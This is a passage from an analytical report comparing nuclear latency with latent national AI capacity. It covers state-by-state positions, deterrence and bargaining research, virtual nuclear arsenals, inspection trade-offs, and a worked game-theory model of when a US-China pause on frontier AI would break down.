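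Policy documents suggest that governments have not fully recognised the problem. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 documents and found that about a third of all references to specific elements of the supply chain were to four of them: public investment, standards bodies, rules on where data is held, and national datasets. The documents did not mention a third of the 137 elements at all. India's policies name eight elements concerned with talent, which shows what the government cares about but is little evidence of what India has.

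In a separate essay, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers cannot achieve independence in AI and would gain more from partnerships built on complementary strengths. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) makes the same case for the United States, on the grounds that no single Western market can match China's combination of protected demand and production capacity. If they are right, a well-advised middle power would spend its money on becoming hard to replace in someone else's supply chain, as South Korea is in memory chips. This would give it more influence over others' capacity, though it would have less latent capacity of its own.

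### A verdict on each state

| State | Position in December 2026 | If an agreement began tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Racing | Latent, with the shortest breakout time |
| China | Racing, and hedging against suppliers | Latent, with a longer breakout time |
| UAE | Host | Latent only if it could run the chips itself |
| Saudi Arabia | Customer, would-be host | Little change |
| Britain | Latent in people, dependent for chips | Latent under a low limit |
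| France | Hedging against suppliers | Latent under a low limit |
| Japan | Supplier of equipment, hedging against dependence | Latent under a low limit |
| South Korea | Supplier of memory, hedging against dependence | Latent once its planned clusters run |
| India | Customer, starting to hedge against suppliers | Latent under a low limit |

The United States has the programme and the clearest concept for using its position, since it treats leadership in AI as a source of power over rivals and allies, but it does not intend to stop. Levite and Dalton treat a state's approach to the nuclear threshold as mainly the result of choices by its officials, whereas companies built US AI capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google alone held about a quarter. Washington could direct these companies in an emergency,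 but the plans behind their capacity are mostly business plans, not government plans to hold it in reserve.

China is racing, but with fewer chips than the United States. Its developers have the same aim as the American ones, and the government has no policy of keeping them behind. Its effort to replace Nvidia with Huawei is a hedge in a different sense, as insurance against losing foreign supply, and the American restrictions strengthen the reason for it. China would be harder to classify after an agreement, because years of building its own chip industry for security reasons would have given it both the capacity to break out and a record of planning for the loss of foreign supply. An observer could read that record as preparation for a breakout, though it would fit ordinary self-reliance equally well.

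Whether the UAE counts as an AI hedger depends on its own engineers. It has money, electricity and the shortest building times in the Carnegie comparison. It also has a concept for using its status, which is to gain influence by making itself useful to American companies. It shows no sign of a plan to convert the foreign clusters, and trying to do so would destroy that status. Saudi Arabia wants the same role but is further behind.

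Britain has more AI researchers than France, though many work for American employers, and it has very few chips of its own. France has plentiful nuclear electricity and a domestic developer, Mistral, that publishes some of its models. Either government could decide to keep a capable team in reserve. Britain already employs people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities, which is useful experience but does not teach them to train such models.

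Japan shows how little a country's nuclear position predicts its place in AI. It is close to the nuclear threshold, but in AI it is a supplier with modest computing capacity and no visible policy of restraint. Its government is funding Rapidus, a new domestic chip maker that aims to produce advanced chips from 2027. If Rapidus succeeded, Japan would have a part of the supply chain that China has been unable to build, but Japan would still need data centres and a frontier AI team.

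South Korea's classification is the most likely to change soon. It makes the memory that every advanced AI chip requires, has several companies training their own models, and has ordered enough chips for a cluster larger than Horinger if it put them in one place. The main delay is that a typical Korean data centre takes forty months to complete. India may take longer. It could move up quickly if it built as fast as the UAE, which in the Carnegie model would make it a more attractive site than the United States, but foreign companies would own much of what was built.

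## What latency is worth to a state that stays within the rules

A state that gains security or influence from capacity it never uses has a reason to stay within the rules. Many officials have believed that latency brings such benefits. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei called the mere capability "the best deterrence". A secret Brazilian document from 1978 credited latency with increasing the country's bargaining power. Before North Korea's first nuclear test, its officials showed a visiting American scientist a glass jar of plutonium metal and told his group that they had now seen the country's deterrent. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of the same name, Fuhrmann (2024) uses such cases to show that leaders believe latency works, but it is harder to establish whether they are right.

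### Deterring without a weapon

To deter an opponent, a state must be able to hurt it or frustrate its plans, and there must be some chance that the state would. The opponent must also believe that it will be spared if it holds back. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only with an implied promise not to shoot someone who stops. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* puts unusual emphasis on this promise. A nuclear-armed state can make it easily because hardly anyone expects an unprovoked nuclear attack, but a state that could build a bomb has to convince others that it won't build one even if they hold back.

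Fuhrmann describes three ways for a latent nuclear state that stays within the rules to deter others. One is deterrence by proliferation, in which the state threatens to build the weapon. The threat can deter because a new nuclear power restricts what other armed forces can do, adds to the risk of accidents and embarrasses the leaders who let it happen. In 1961 Egypt's President Nasser said his country would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. A state can also use the threat to put pressure on a protector. In 1973, before Spain joined NATO, its government gave the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study showing that it could build a bomb quickly.

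In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb after a war starts and then use it. A 1999 American intelligence assessment estimated that Japan could make a crude device in about a year, so China or North Korea would have to consider that a long war with Japan might end in a nuclear attack. Nuclear threats often come late in a war. President Nixon's nuclear alert over Vietnam came in October 1969, about four years after the first American combat troops arrived, and many latent states could have built a bomb in that time.

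Deterrence by doubt depends on an opponent's fear that the bomb already exists, and that fear may not be enough. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device, but the coalition attacked anyway. Saddam had ordered a crash programme the previous August, hoping for a weapon by April 1991, but the coalition freed Kuwait in February.

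### Why the threats often fail, and what helps

The biggest problem with latency as a deterrent is the delay before a bomb is ready. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to consider a bomb that doesn't exist yet. It may also expect to win, or to destroy the programme, before then. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939. Even an attacker that expects punishment may care less about it if it comes years later, perhaps under another leader. Fuhrmann thinks latency would protect a state from something like the 2003 invasion of Iraq only if the state were within days of having a bomb.

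Arming also harms the state that threatens to do it. It brings sanctions and strains alliances, and a government can do it only once, so opponents may not believe the threat in a minor dispute. The threat can also prompt a rival to arm or attack first.

Fuhrmann argues that an enrichment or reprocessing plant shortens the time a state needs to build a bomb and, because it is costly, convinces others that the state is serious. In the early 1980s Belgium might have been able to build a bomb sooner than Argentina, but Argentina was the one actively working on fissile material and the one that worried other governments. A programme with several plants is also harder to destroy in one raid.

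A threat to build a bomb is more believable when the stakes are high. Nobody would expect Japan to build one because Russian aircraft briefly entered its airspace, as they did in 2006. But during the 1982 Falklands war, White House staff warned that a humiliating defeat would make an Argentine nuclear capability "virtually guaranteed".

The remaining remedy is restraint, which reassures rivals. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) allows that a restrained state may still show some interest in the bomb. He calls a programme unrestrained when the leadership has decided to build a bomb, gives the programme high priority with broad domestic support, and has no intention of turning back. Restraint is essential for deterrence by proliferation, since a rival has no reason to hold back if it expects the state to build the bomb regardless.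 But it weakens deterrence by doubt, because a state that proves it has no bomb removes the uncertainty. Restraint also does little when the rival is more worried about another country. North Korea had reason to expect that its 2006 test would harden South Korean attitudes, but it was more worried about the United States.

Iran illustrates how difficult it can be to deter attack with latency. In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the technology to use its latency, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was bent on building a weapon. He thought this belief ruled out deterrence by proliferation, but that Iran could still rely on delayed attack or doubt. Two months later, Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Fuhrmann (2026) still held that the right conditions improve a state's chances, but called the path potentially "rocky and uncertain".

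### Bargaining with a programme

Besides deterring others, a state can use its nuclear programme to extract concessions, which political scientists call compellence. Volpe (2023) asks why some states have won concessions from superpowers by threatening to build the bomb while many others have failed. His answer, already set out in *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017), is that there is a sweet spot between too little latency and too much. A state with too little makes an empty threat, while nobody believes that a state with too much will stop, whatever it receives in return.

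The reasoning is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose another government estimates the chance that a state will build a bomb if it gets nothing, and the chance if it gets what it wants. The difference is what a concession buys. These figures are invented:

| Stage of the programme | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance with a deal | What the deal buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
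| First enrichment plant | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Fissile material and a tested design | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The state in the last row is the most dangerous, but its promise is worth less than half as much as that of the state in the middle row.

Fuhrmann and Volpe disagree about how soon the value of latency falls as a state gets closer to the bomb. Fuhrmann expects a closer state to have more influence, provided it can still show restraint by keeping to the NPT, avoiding work on explosives and not preparing a test site. Volpe accepts that agreements can show restraint, but thinks that a state that has produced fissile material would have to give up too much to send a convincing signal. Japan's case supports Fuhrmann's view, since it has a large stock of plutonium and almost nobody believes it is racing for a bomb. Iran before the 2025 bombing fits Volpe's view better.

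Part of the disagreement comes from their different subjects. A superpower makes concessions to get a programme stopped, so it will concede less if it doubts that the programme will stop. A state that deters invasion by threatening a delayed attack needs less trust from its enemy, and each month it cuts from the time needed to build a weapon strengthens the threat. Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* is about how weak states get concessions from strong ones, where the need for assurance is greatest.

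American allies are in the best position to bargain in this way. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) point out in *Hedging Our Bets* that West Germany used its latent capacity to get better terms for giving up the bomb. But the threat depends on the protector objecting to an allied bomb. Donald Trump has at times endorsed a Japanese bomb, and Fuhrmann notes that if this became American policy, Japan's threat to build one would lose its force in Washington. The threat might still influence Beijing. As vice president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea.

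### What the statistics can show

An early statistical test used Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of plants and covered pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000. With other factors held at their averages, latent states were nearly 40 per cent less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute, which can mean threats or shows of force as well as fighting. Such disputes are rare in any given pair and year, so the absolute reduction in risk is small. The test also included the list's laboratory-scale plants.

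Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), reached the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They used a different design, counted only violent disputes, and found no significant link between latency and being attacked. They also found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes. Latent states started more disputes in the earlier test too, but the effect disappeared once the test controlled for which states were pursuing weapons.

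While these studies tested whether latency works on average, Fuhrmann's book considers whether it works for states that show restraint. Working with nuclear engineers, he identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. *Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024), the book's statistical chapter, examines fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and deployments of American troops.

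In his talk, Fuhrmann gives figures for how similar rival states' foreign policy preferences were from 1946 to 2010, measured by their votes at the United Nations. He matched or weighted pairs of rivals in which one state became latent to make them comparable with pairs in which neither did, then compared how the two groups changed over time (difference-in-differences). When the latent state had a restrained programme, the rivals' preferences became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least the next six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar.

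The talk gives only the direction of the effects on other outcomes. Restrained latent states faced fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained states allied with the US eventually received more US troops. Unrestrained states deterred conflict much less reliably, and they risked arms races and preventive attacks.

Fuhrmann's distinction may explain some of the disagreement. At the middle of each of his ranges, restraint improves alignment in UN votes by 10 per cent and racing worsens it by 21. If two in three latent states were restrained, the average effect would be close to zero, and combining the two groups in one study would make latency appear to have no effect. That doesn't settle the question, because UN votes are a weak measure of whether one country is afraid to attack another.

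All of these studies face the problem that states don't acquire enrichment plants at random. Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards latency, while energy needs generally do not. Of the 32 states they counted, only five had never had a weapons programme. A state with dangerous enemies will have more disputes whether or not it enriches uranium, which makes latency look less useful than it is. Alliances and wealth make it look more useful than it is, since other countries might have left a rich American ally alone anyway.

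Fuhrmann's method controls for constant differences between pairs of states, such as an old border quarrel, but it can't fully control for things that change at the same time as the nuclear programme. A government may keep its programme restrained because relations with a rival are already improving. This may have happened in Argentina and Brazil, whose relations warmed in the 1980s as both returned to civilian rule. If restraint was partly a result of better relations, the 8 to 12 per cent estimate overstates the effect of latency.

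The number of countries is also small. Lodgaard, reviewing the book, reports that 13 countries got only as far as laboratory quantities of fissile material, ten could make enough for at least one bomb but did not build one, and another ten built nuclear weapons. The thousands of observations of pairs of states come from these few national histories. Fuhrmann regards the statistics as secondary to his twenty case studies, because he could record what a state was doing but not what its rivals thought it was doing. Israeli officials, for example, have disagreed among themselves about Iran's intentions.

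The evidence suggests that latency sometimes helps a restrained state, particularly with its allies, but it doesn't show that latency reliably prevents attack.

### Delayed attack: what would survive

In an AI version of deterrence by delayed attack, a state would threaten to train a powerful model after a war began and use it against the attacker. This would work only if enough chips, power and people survived the opening strikes.

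Model weights would survive easily, since a government can copy a file and store it in several vaults. Data centres are much more exposed. Horinger's cooling units show up in satellite images, whereas Iran had put its Fordow plant deep under a mountain. Attackers also hesitate to bomb operating reactors because of the radiation, which a data centre would not release. The political backlash from cutting off its civilian customers might deter an attack, though probably less than radiation would.

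The longer the war lasts, the less computing capacity would need to survive. At 35 per cent of peak performance, about 18,400 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. That is less than a quarter of Horinger's capacity, and with chips as inefficient as Huawei's it would draw roughly 39 megawatts, so a government could plausibly keep such a site in reserve. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take ten times as many chips, more than twice Horinger's capacity. Even a million H100s would need 33 days for the larger run, and Baghdad fell three weeks after the 2003 invasion began, so latency of this kind would not protect a government from a quick defeat.

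For latency to deter an attack, the attacker must also fear the result. Everyone has known since Hiroshima what one bomb does, but nobody is as sure what a state could do to an enemy with a newly trained model, or how long it would need to turn the model into an effective weapon. An opponent could reasonably discount a threat that is both delayed and vague. AI might even weaken deterrence through nuclear latency, because it could help attackers find hidden facilities. Fuhrmann said in his talk that any technology that makes a state less confident that it can retaliate is probably destabilising.

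For the strongest AI powers, the models they already have would matter more in a war than the ones they could train later. Those models are existing capability rather than latency.

### The threat to build

Deterrence by proliferation works only if others fear the new capability and believe that the state would otherwise do without it. Neither condition holds for most countries in the current AI race. Governments already expect American and Chinese developers to train the best models they can, so they would be unlikely to believe an offer to refrain.

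The promise is also more expensive to keep than its nuclear equivalent. A bomb earns nothing in peacetime, so a state that gives it up loses no income. A better model earns money, improves other industries and helps to build the next model. A state with a large AI industry therefore resembles the state in the last row of the bargaining table, which others expect to go ahead with or without a deal.

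A state further behind would change very little by building a model that only matches one anyone can download, whereas even a crude first bomb would change how its neighbours treat it. To cause alarm, a state would need to be able to reach the frontier, and outside the United States only China is close.

It is also unclear whether Washington would object if its allies tried to build frontier AI, since it lets Nvidia sell them the chips. Japan's implicit threat to build nuclear weapons would lose its force if the United States welcomed a Japanese bomb, and allies that could build frontier AI already face a similar problem. A middle power that wanted more favorable terms from the United States would do better to threaten to buy Chinese AI systems or to restrict supplies of something the Americans need, as South Korea could with memory chips.

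The mechanism fits much better after two leading powers have agreed to pause. Each could threaten to resume training if the other did, the same kind of threat Nasser made to Israel. Both countries could restart a large run within weeks, so the threat would be quick to carry out, and a breach that threatened either country's security would create the high stakes that make such a threat believable.

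The threat to resume development would still deter some states more than others. If governments care mainly about who is ahead, a leader that cheats may not mind provoking a follower into resuming, because it expects to stay in front. The follower has more to fear if the leader resumes. If governments instead fear that any sufficiently advanced model might escape human control, the follower's threat also frightens the leader, but it is hard to make credible because carrying it out would endanger the follower too. Nuclear latency has a milder version of this problem, since arming has drawbacks for the state that does it.

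### Doubt about models on public sale

A latent nuclear state can leave others uncertain about its capability because it doesn't need to show anyone a bomb. AI companies have to show their models to customers, and outsiders test the models as soon as they appear. The public scores set a minimum for what a country can do, but they don't cover finished models that companies haven't released.

Commercial pressure currently limits this uncertainty. A company gives up revenue every month it withholds a much better model, so it is unlikely to do so for long without a reason. A state laboratory has no such pressure, but it needs so many chips and experienced staff that outsiders might notice.

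This sort of doubt also deters poorly. Schwarzkopf was unsure whether Iraq had a bomb, but he knew what a bomb could do to an army crossing a desert. A government that suspects a rival has an unreleased model may not know which attack to fear, and so may not know what to avoid doing. The suspicion could just as easily lead it to speed up its own programme.

An agreement to pause would make it much harder for a state to tell whether its rival secretly had a model above the limit. Every company would release models at or below the limit, so public benchmarks would look the same either way. Commercial pressure would no longer bring a secret model into the open, because nobody could legally sell it. A state that kept its word would gain some deterrence from its rival's uncertainty without doing anything, but it would face the same uncertainty about its rival. If it opened its data centres to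 inspectors to prove its restraint, it would lose whatever protection its rival's uncertainty provided.

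## Whether a latent state will comply or cheat

Latent capacity makes it less risky for a state to keep a promise of restraint, because the state can catch up quickly if a rival cheats. But the same plants and people would also let the state cheat quickly. Long before anyone applied the question to AI, nuclear strategists argued about which effect would dominate if the nuclear powers dismantled their weapons but kept the ability to rebuild them.

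### Deterrence without assembled weapons

The idea dates from the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in which American officials proposed that an international authority run the dangerous atomic plants. They admitted that the authority could not defend a plant against the army of the country around it, so they suggested spreading the plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others would do the same, and the first would gain no lasting advantage.

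*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea through the following decades. The strategist Herman Kahn argued that a country able to rearm quickly could sign arms control agreements more safely, because cheating would only start an arms race. In 1984 the disarmament activist Jonathan Schell proposed abolishing nuclear weapons while letting states stay ready to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint".

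Mazarr took up the idea after the Cold War in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995) and in a book he edited in 1997. In the book's version, states would keep their missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads in separate pieces, and could rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Nobody could launch a weapon by accident, and the threat to rebuild would still deter an attack.

Suppose one state cheats and rebuilds first. Its rivals notice and rebuild too, which restores the old balance. The cheater has lost the agreement in exchange for a short monopoly, and if that monopoly is too short to use, cheating is not worthwhile. The speed of rearmament therefore matters a great deal, and Sagan asked whether disarmed states would need five days, five weeks, five months or five years to rearm.

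India kept its arsenal largely in pieces for years. Gill recommended in *Better late than never* that Britain do something similar, with missile submarine crews keeping the weapons' components apart at sea. The proposal relies on submarines because the threat to rebuild works only if enough of the parts would survive an attack.

### A race to rearm

In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) doubted that such a world would be safer than one with some ready weapons. He argued that if a major war looked likely, each government would start rebuilding because it would expect the others to do so. The United States had built its first bombs from nothing in about five years, mostly during a war, and a former nuclear power would need far less time. Each government would probably have hidden some material, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer compartment.

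Schelling expected that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". That government could use them on its rival's rebuilding plants, or threaten to do so unless the rival stopped. Governments would know this in peacetime, so they would keep hair-trigger plans for rebuilding and lists of targets in other countries, and hold regular drills.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that only finished weapons deter, also objected to virtual arsenals. He worried that a state could seize territory before its rivals rearmed and then dare them to fight a nuclear war over it. Kahn had seen the value of being able to rearm, but he also recognized that a hidden cache of a few bombs, which would change little between states with thousands, could be decisive between states with none.

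Mazarr replied that states were very unlikely to adopt a policy of launching weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford doubts that this restraint would hold in a crisis, when the faster side could see a chance to stop its opponent from rearming at all. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argued that the first rebuilt forces would steady the crisis. Ford considers this a damaging concession, because if ready weapons steady a crisis, it is unclear why states should dismantle them.

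Great powers have never tried the arrangement. India and Pakistan lived with something like it in the 1990s without either attacking the other's nuclear sites, but both tested weapons openly in 1998. The risk seems to depend mostly on whether one side can rebuild much faster and whether the slower side's plants would survive a strike. If both can rebuild at about the same speed and protect their plants, neither gains much by starting first. As a remedy, Schelling tentatively proposed a crash "rearmament agreement", in which the rivals would rebuild small arsenals together under the inspections they had already accepted for disarmament.

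The United States and China would be in a similar position after a pause on frontier AI, since both could restart a large training run within weeks. If one did, the other would have less reason to strike at once than in the nuclear case, because a newly trained model is not yet a weapon. In other respects the AI case is worse. A nuclear monopoly ends when the rival builds its own weapons, whereas a lead in AI may grow. Large data centres also can't be hidden from attack the way nuclear weapons can be hidden in submarines.

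### What inspectors learn

Rivals can respond to cheating only if they detect it in time. With enough inspection, both sides could save money by not arming, and neither would have to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states don't allow this because an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base.

In their model, one state might arm, and the other can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. The amount of monitoring determines how likely the second state is to notice. An agreement has to satisfy two requirements:

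- **Transparency:** monitoring must make detection likely enough that the first state would lose by cheating.
- **Security:** monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement.

The transparency requirement sets the minimum amount of monitoring, and the security requirement sets the maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and the two states could always find an acceptable agreement, even if one of them could arm very fast.

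Latency raises the floor on monitoring because a state that is proficient in nuclear technology would succeed sooner if it cheated. Civilian uses for the same equipment raise the floor too. The floor also depends on what the agreement bans. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on making fissile material needs inspections at a few large, slow plants. A ban on turning freely available material into weapons might need them at many military bases, where workers could pass the activity off as conventional explosives testing.

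Iraq shows how an honest state can fail to prove its honesty. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003.

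Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

Catching cheating on an AI agreement would take extensive inspection, because a breakout could start quickly and is hard to tell from permitted work. How much inspection a state can safely allow depends on what else inspectors might see at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on the country, and most dangerous in a secretive state whose armed forces run the sites. Companies own most large American data centres, but their customers include government departments,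 so even there the safe amount of inspection may be small. Satellites can show that a country is building a large data centre, much as spies could count battleships, but not what its chips are computing.

### The payoffs in Gan's game

Gan models the choice between complying and cheating as a game between two countries that might pause frontier AI. The game covers one review date at a time. Each government either pauses or secretly advances, and its payoff depends on what the other does.

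Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the additional value of controlling the most powerful AI at 4. If neither country gets ahead, each expects half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
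|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If its rival pauses, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

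### The price of deterrence

Monitoring changes this by making it likely that a cheater will be caught in time. Let m be the average number of findings a month that the monitoring would produce about a country that is cheating, and let w be the response window in months. Findings arrive at random, so the cheater escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. The average payoff from cheating is therefore

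3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Complying pays 2.5, so a country has no reason to cheat if

e^(−mw) ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 1.5/2.2

Taking logarithms gives Gan's deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. A shorter window requires more monitoring because a finding stays useful for less time.

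Monitoring also has to be affordable. Gan assumes that it costs each country 27 times m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. That is one every 18 months. The two conditions are compatible only if 0.383/w is at most 0.0556, which means

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

This is the critical window. With a shorter window, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

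Combining this number with the shrinking window described earlier gives the date when the agreement fails. That window starts at twelve months for a follower six months behind.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of the monitoring needed | Payoff left after paying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
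| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, both countries would do better to race, for a payoff of 1.0, than to fund enough monitoring. So the agreement fails even though neither country has broken it.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last date on which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
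| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | Month 10.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | Month 2.5 |
| Follower keeps pace without diffusion | Never |
| Leader expects 55% of control in a race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | Month 25.5 |

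The cost of monitoring matters most. At half the cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, and cooperation lasts until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before it ends. At twice the cost, the critical window is 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower needs for a breakout even on the first day.

During the pause, the window shrinks by about a quarter of a month every month, so each month a government spends deciding how to respond shortens the agreement by about four months. Critics of the 2015 Iran deal worried about the same bureaucratic delay. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify nuclear arms cuts, which treated collecting information, judging its significance and responding in time as separate tasks. In the main example the response is immediate, which no real government could manage.

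More similar countries find it harder to cooperate because the response window is shorter from the start. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement with such a follower could begin only if monitoring were much cheaper. A leader that wants a lasting pause therefore has reason to care about how its rival progresses as well as how far behind it is.

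Between countries with equal models, cooperation depends on how large a lead a cheater needs. If any lead is enough, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If the cheater needs a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress, cooperation never starts at the assumed cost of monitoring. If it needs twelve months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

The same calculation casts doubt on the main result. Gan calculates how the follower's window shrinks but fixes the leader's at twelve months throughout the pause. The leader also accumulates chips and could cheat. If its window shrinks in the same way and a twelve-month lead is decisive, the agreement ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

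Unequal prospects in a race also affect how long the agreement lasts. If the leader expects 55 per cent of the control, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so the agreement ends in month 10.8. If the leader expects only 45 per cent, it lasts until month 25.7.

### Agreeing on safety research

Gan suggests that both countries could lengthen an agreement without more frequent inspections by committing to the same amount of safety research during the pause. In the model, this research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The commitment would lapse if either country cheated, so it would raise the value of cooperating without raising the value of a breakout.

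In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a reduction of 32 per cent before rounding. Gan applies the same proportional reduction to the 10 per cent chance in the game, lowering it to 6.8 per cent. The payoff from cooperating then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

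That gain depends on applying a proportion to a number Gan chose. Risk falls by only 0.7 percentage points in the simulation, compared with 3.2 in the game. Gan calculates that each point of reduction lengthens the agreement by about two months, so the simulation's reduction would add only about a month and a half. The gain also disappears if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

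### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the date when the agreement ends is sensitive to them. If control is worth 5 instead of 4, the critical window lengthens to about 8.1 months and the agreement ends around month 14. If control is worth 3, the window shortens to about 4.6 months and the agreement lasts until around month 30. A government that thought AI would decide the future balance of power would presumably assign control a much higher value.

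The model's standard of deterrence is also weak, and few governments would call it verification. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. It is deterred only because the 32 per cent chance of ending up in a race lowers its average payoff to what it would get by complying. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, a cheater would have a 51 per cent chance of escaping detection through the twelve-month window at the start of the pause. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what cooperation is worth to it.

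The monitoring cost of 27 in Gan's game covers only resources and leaves out exposure, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle. If exposure raised that cost by half, the critical window would be about 10.3 months and the agreement would end before month 6. Even this understates the problem, because an inspecting state that learned enough might do better by attacking, and the game does not include that option.

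Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. In practice, a false alarm could restart the race, and a government might keep a true finding secret to protect its source. The game also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because a country that cheated would lose the benefit of future agreements as well as the present one.

Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, racing remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. Pausing at the start would give it an average payoff of about 0.73 before the cost of monitoring, compared with 1.0 from racing. Schelling's disarmed governments likewise rearm because each expects the others to. An agreement therefore also needs a way to make each government confident that the other will comply.

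The game's chances of catastrophe are much lower than those in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the analysis, where racing from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A race that dangerous is a good reason to agree to a pause, but it also makes the threat to restart hard to believe. With the game's numbers, a leader that caught the follower cheating would restart, because regaining its share of control is worth 1.2 and rejoining the race costs 0.8. With an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, regaining control is worth only 0.4, less than the 0.6 in extra development costs alone. The leader would rather keep waiting, and if the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring will deter it from cheating.

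Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so in Gan's calculation the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Both countries would then cooperate only until month 10.4, and nothing in the model would keep the follower from cheating during the first six months. If full-speed development carries a lower, 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation ends in month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 5.3.

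## When latency invites a preventive strike

In Gan's game, a government that suspects its rival of cheating can either wait or race, but a real government could also attack the rival's plants. Political scientists call an attack preventive if it aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, and pre-emptive if it aims to forestall an imminent attack. Latent states are tempting targets for preventive attacks because bombs can destroy their plants and these states do not yet have the weapon that would make bombing them too dangerous.

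### A promise that will not last

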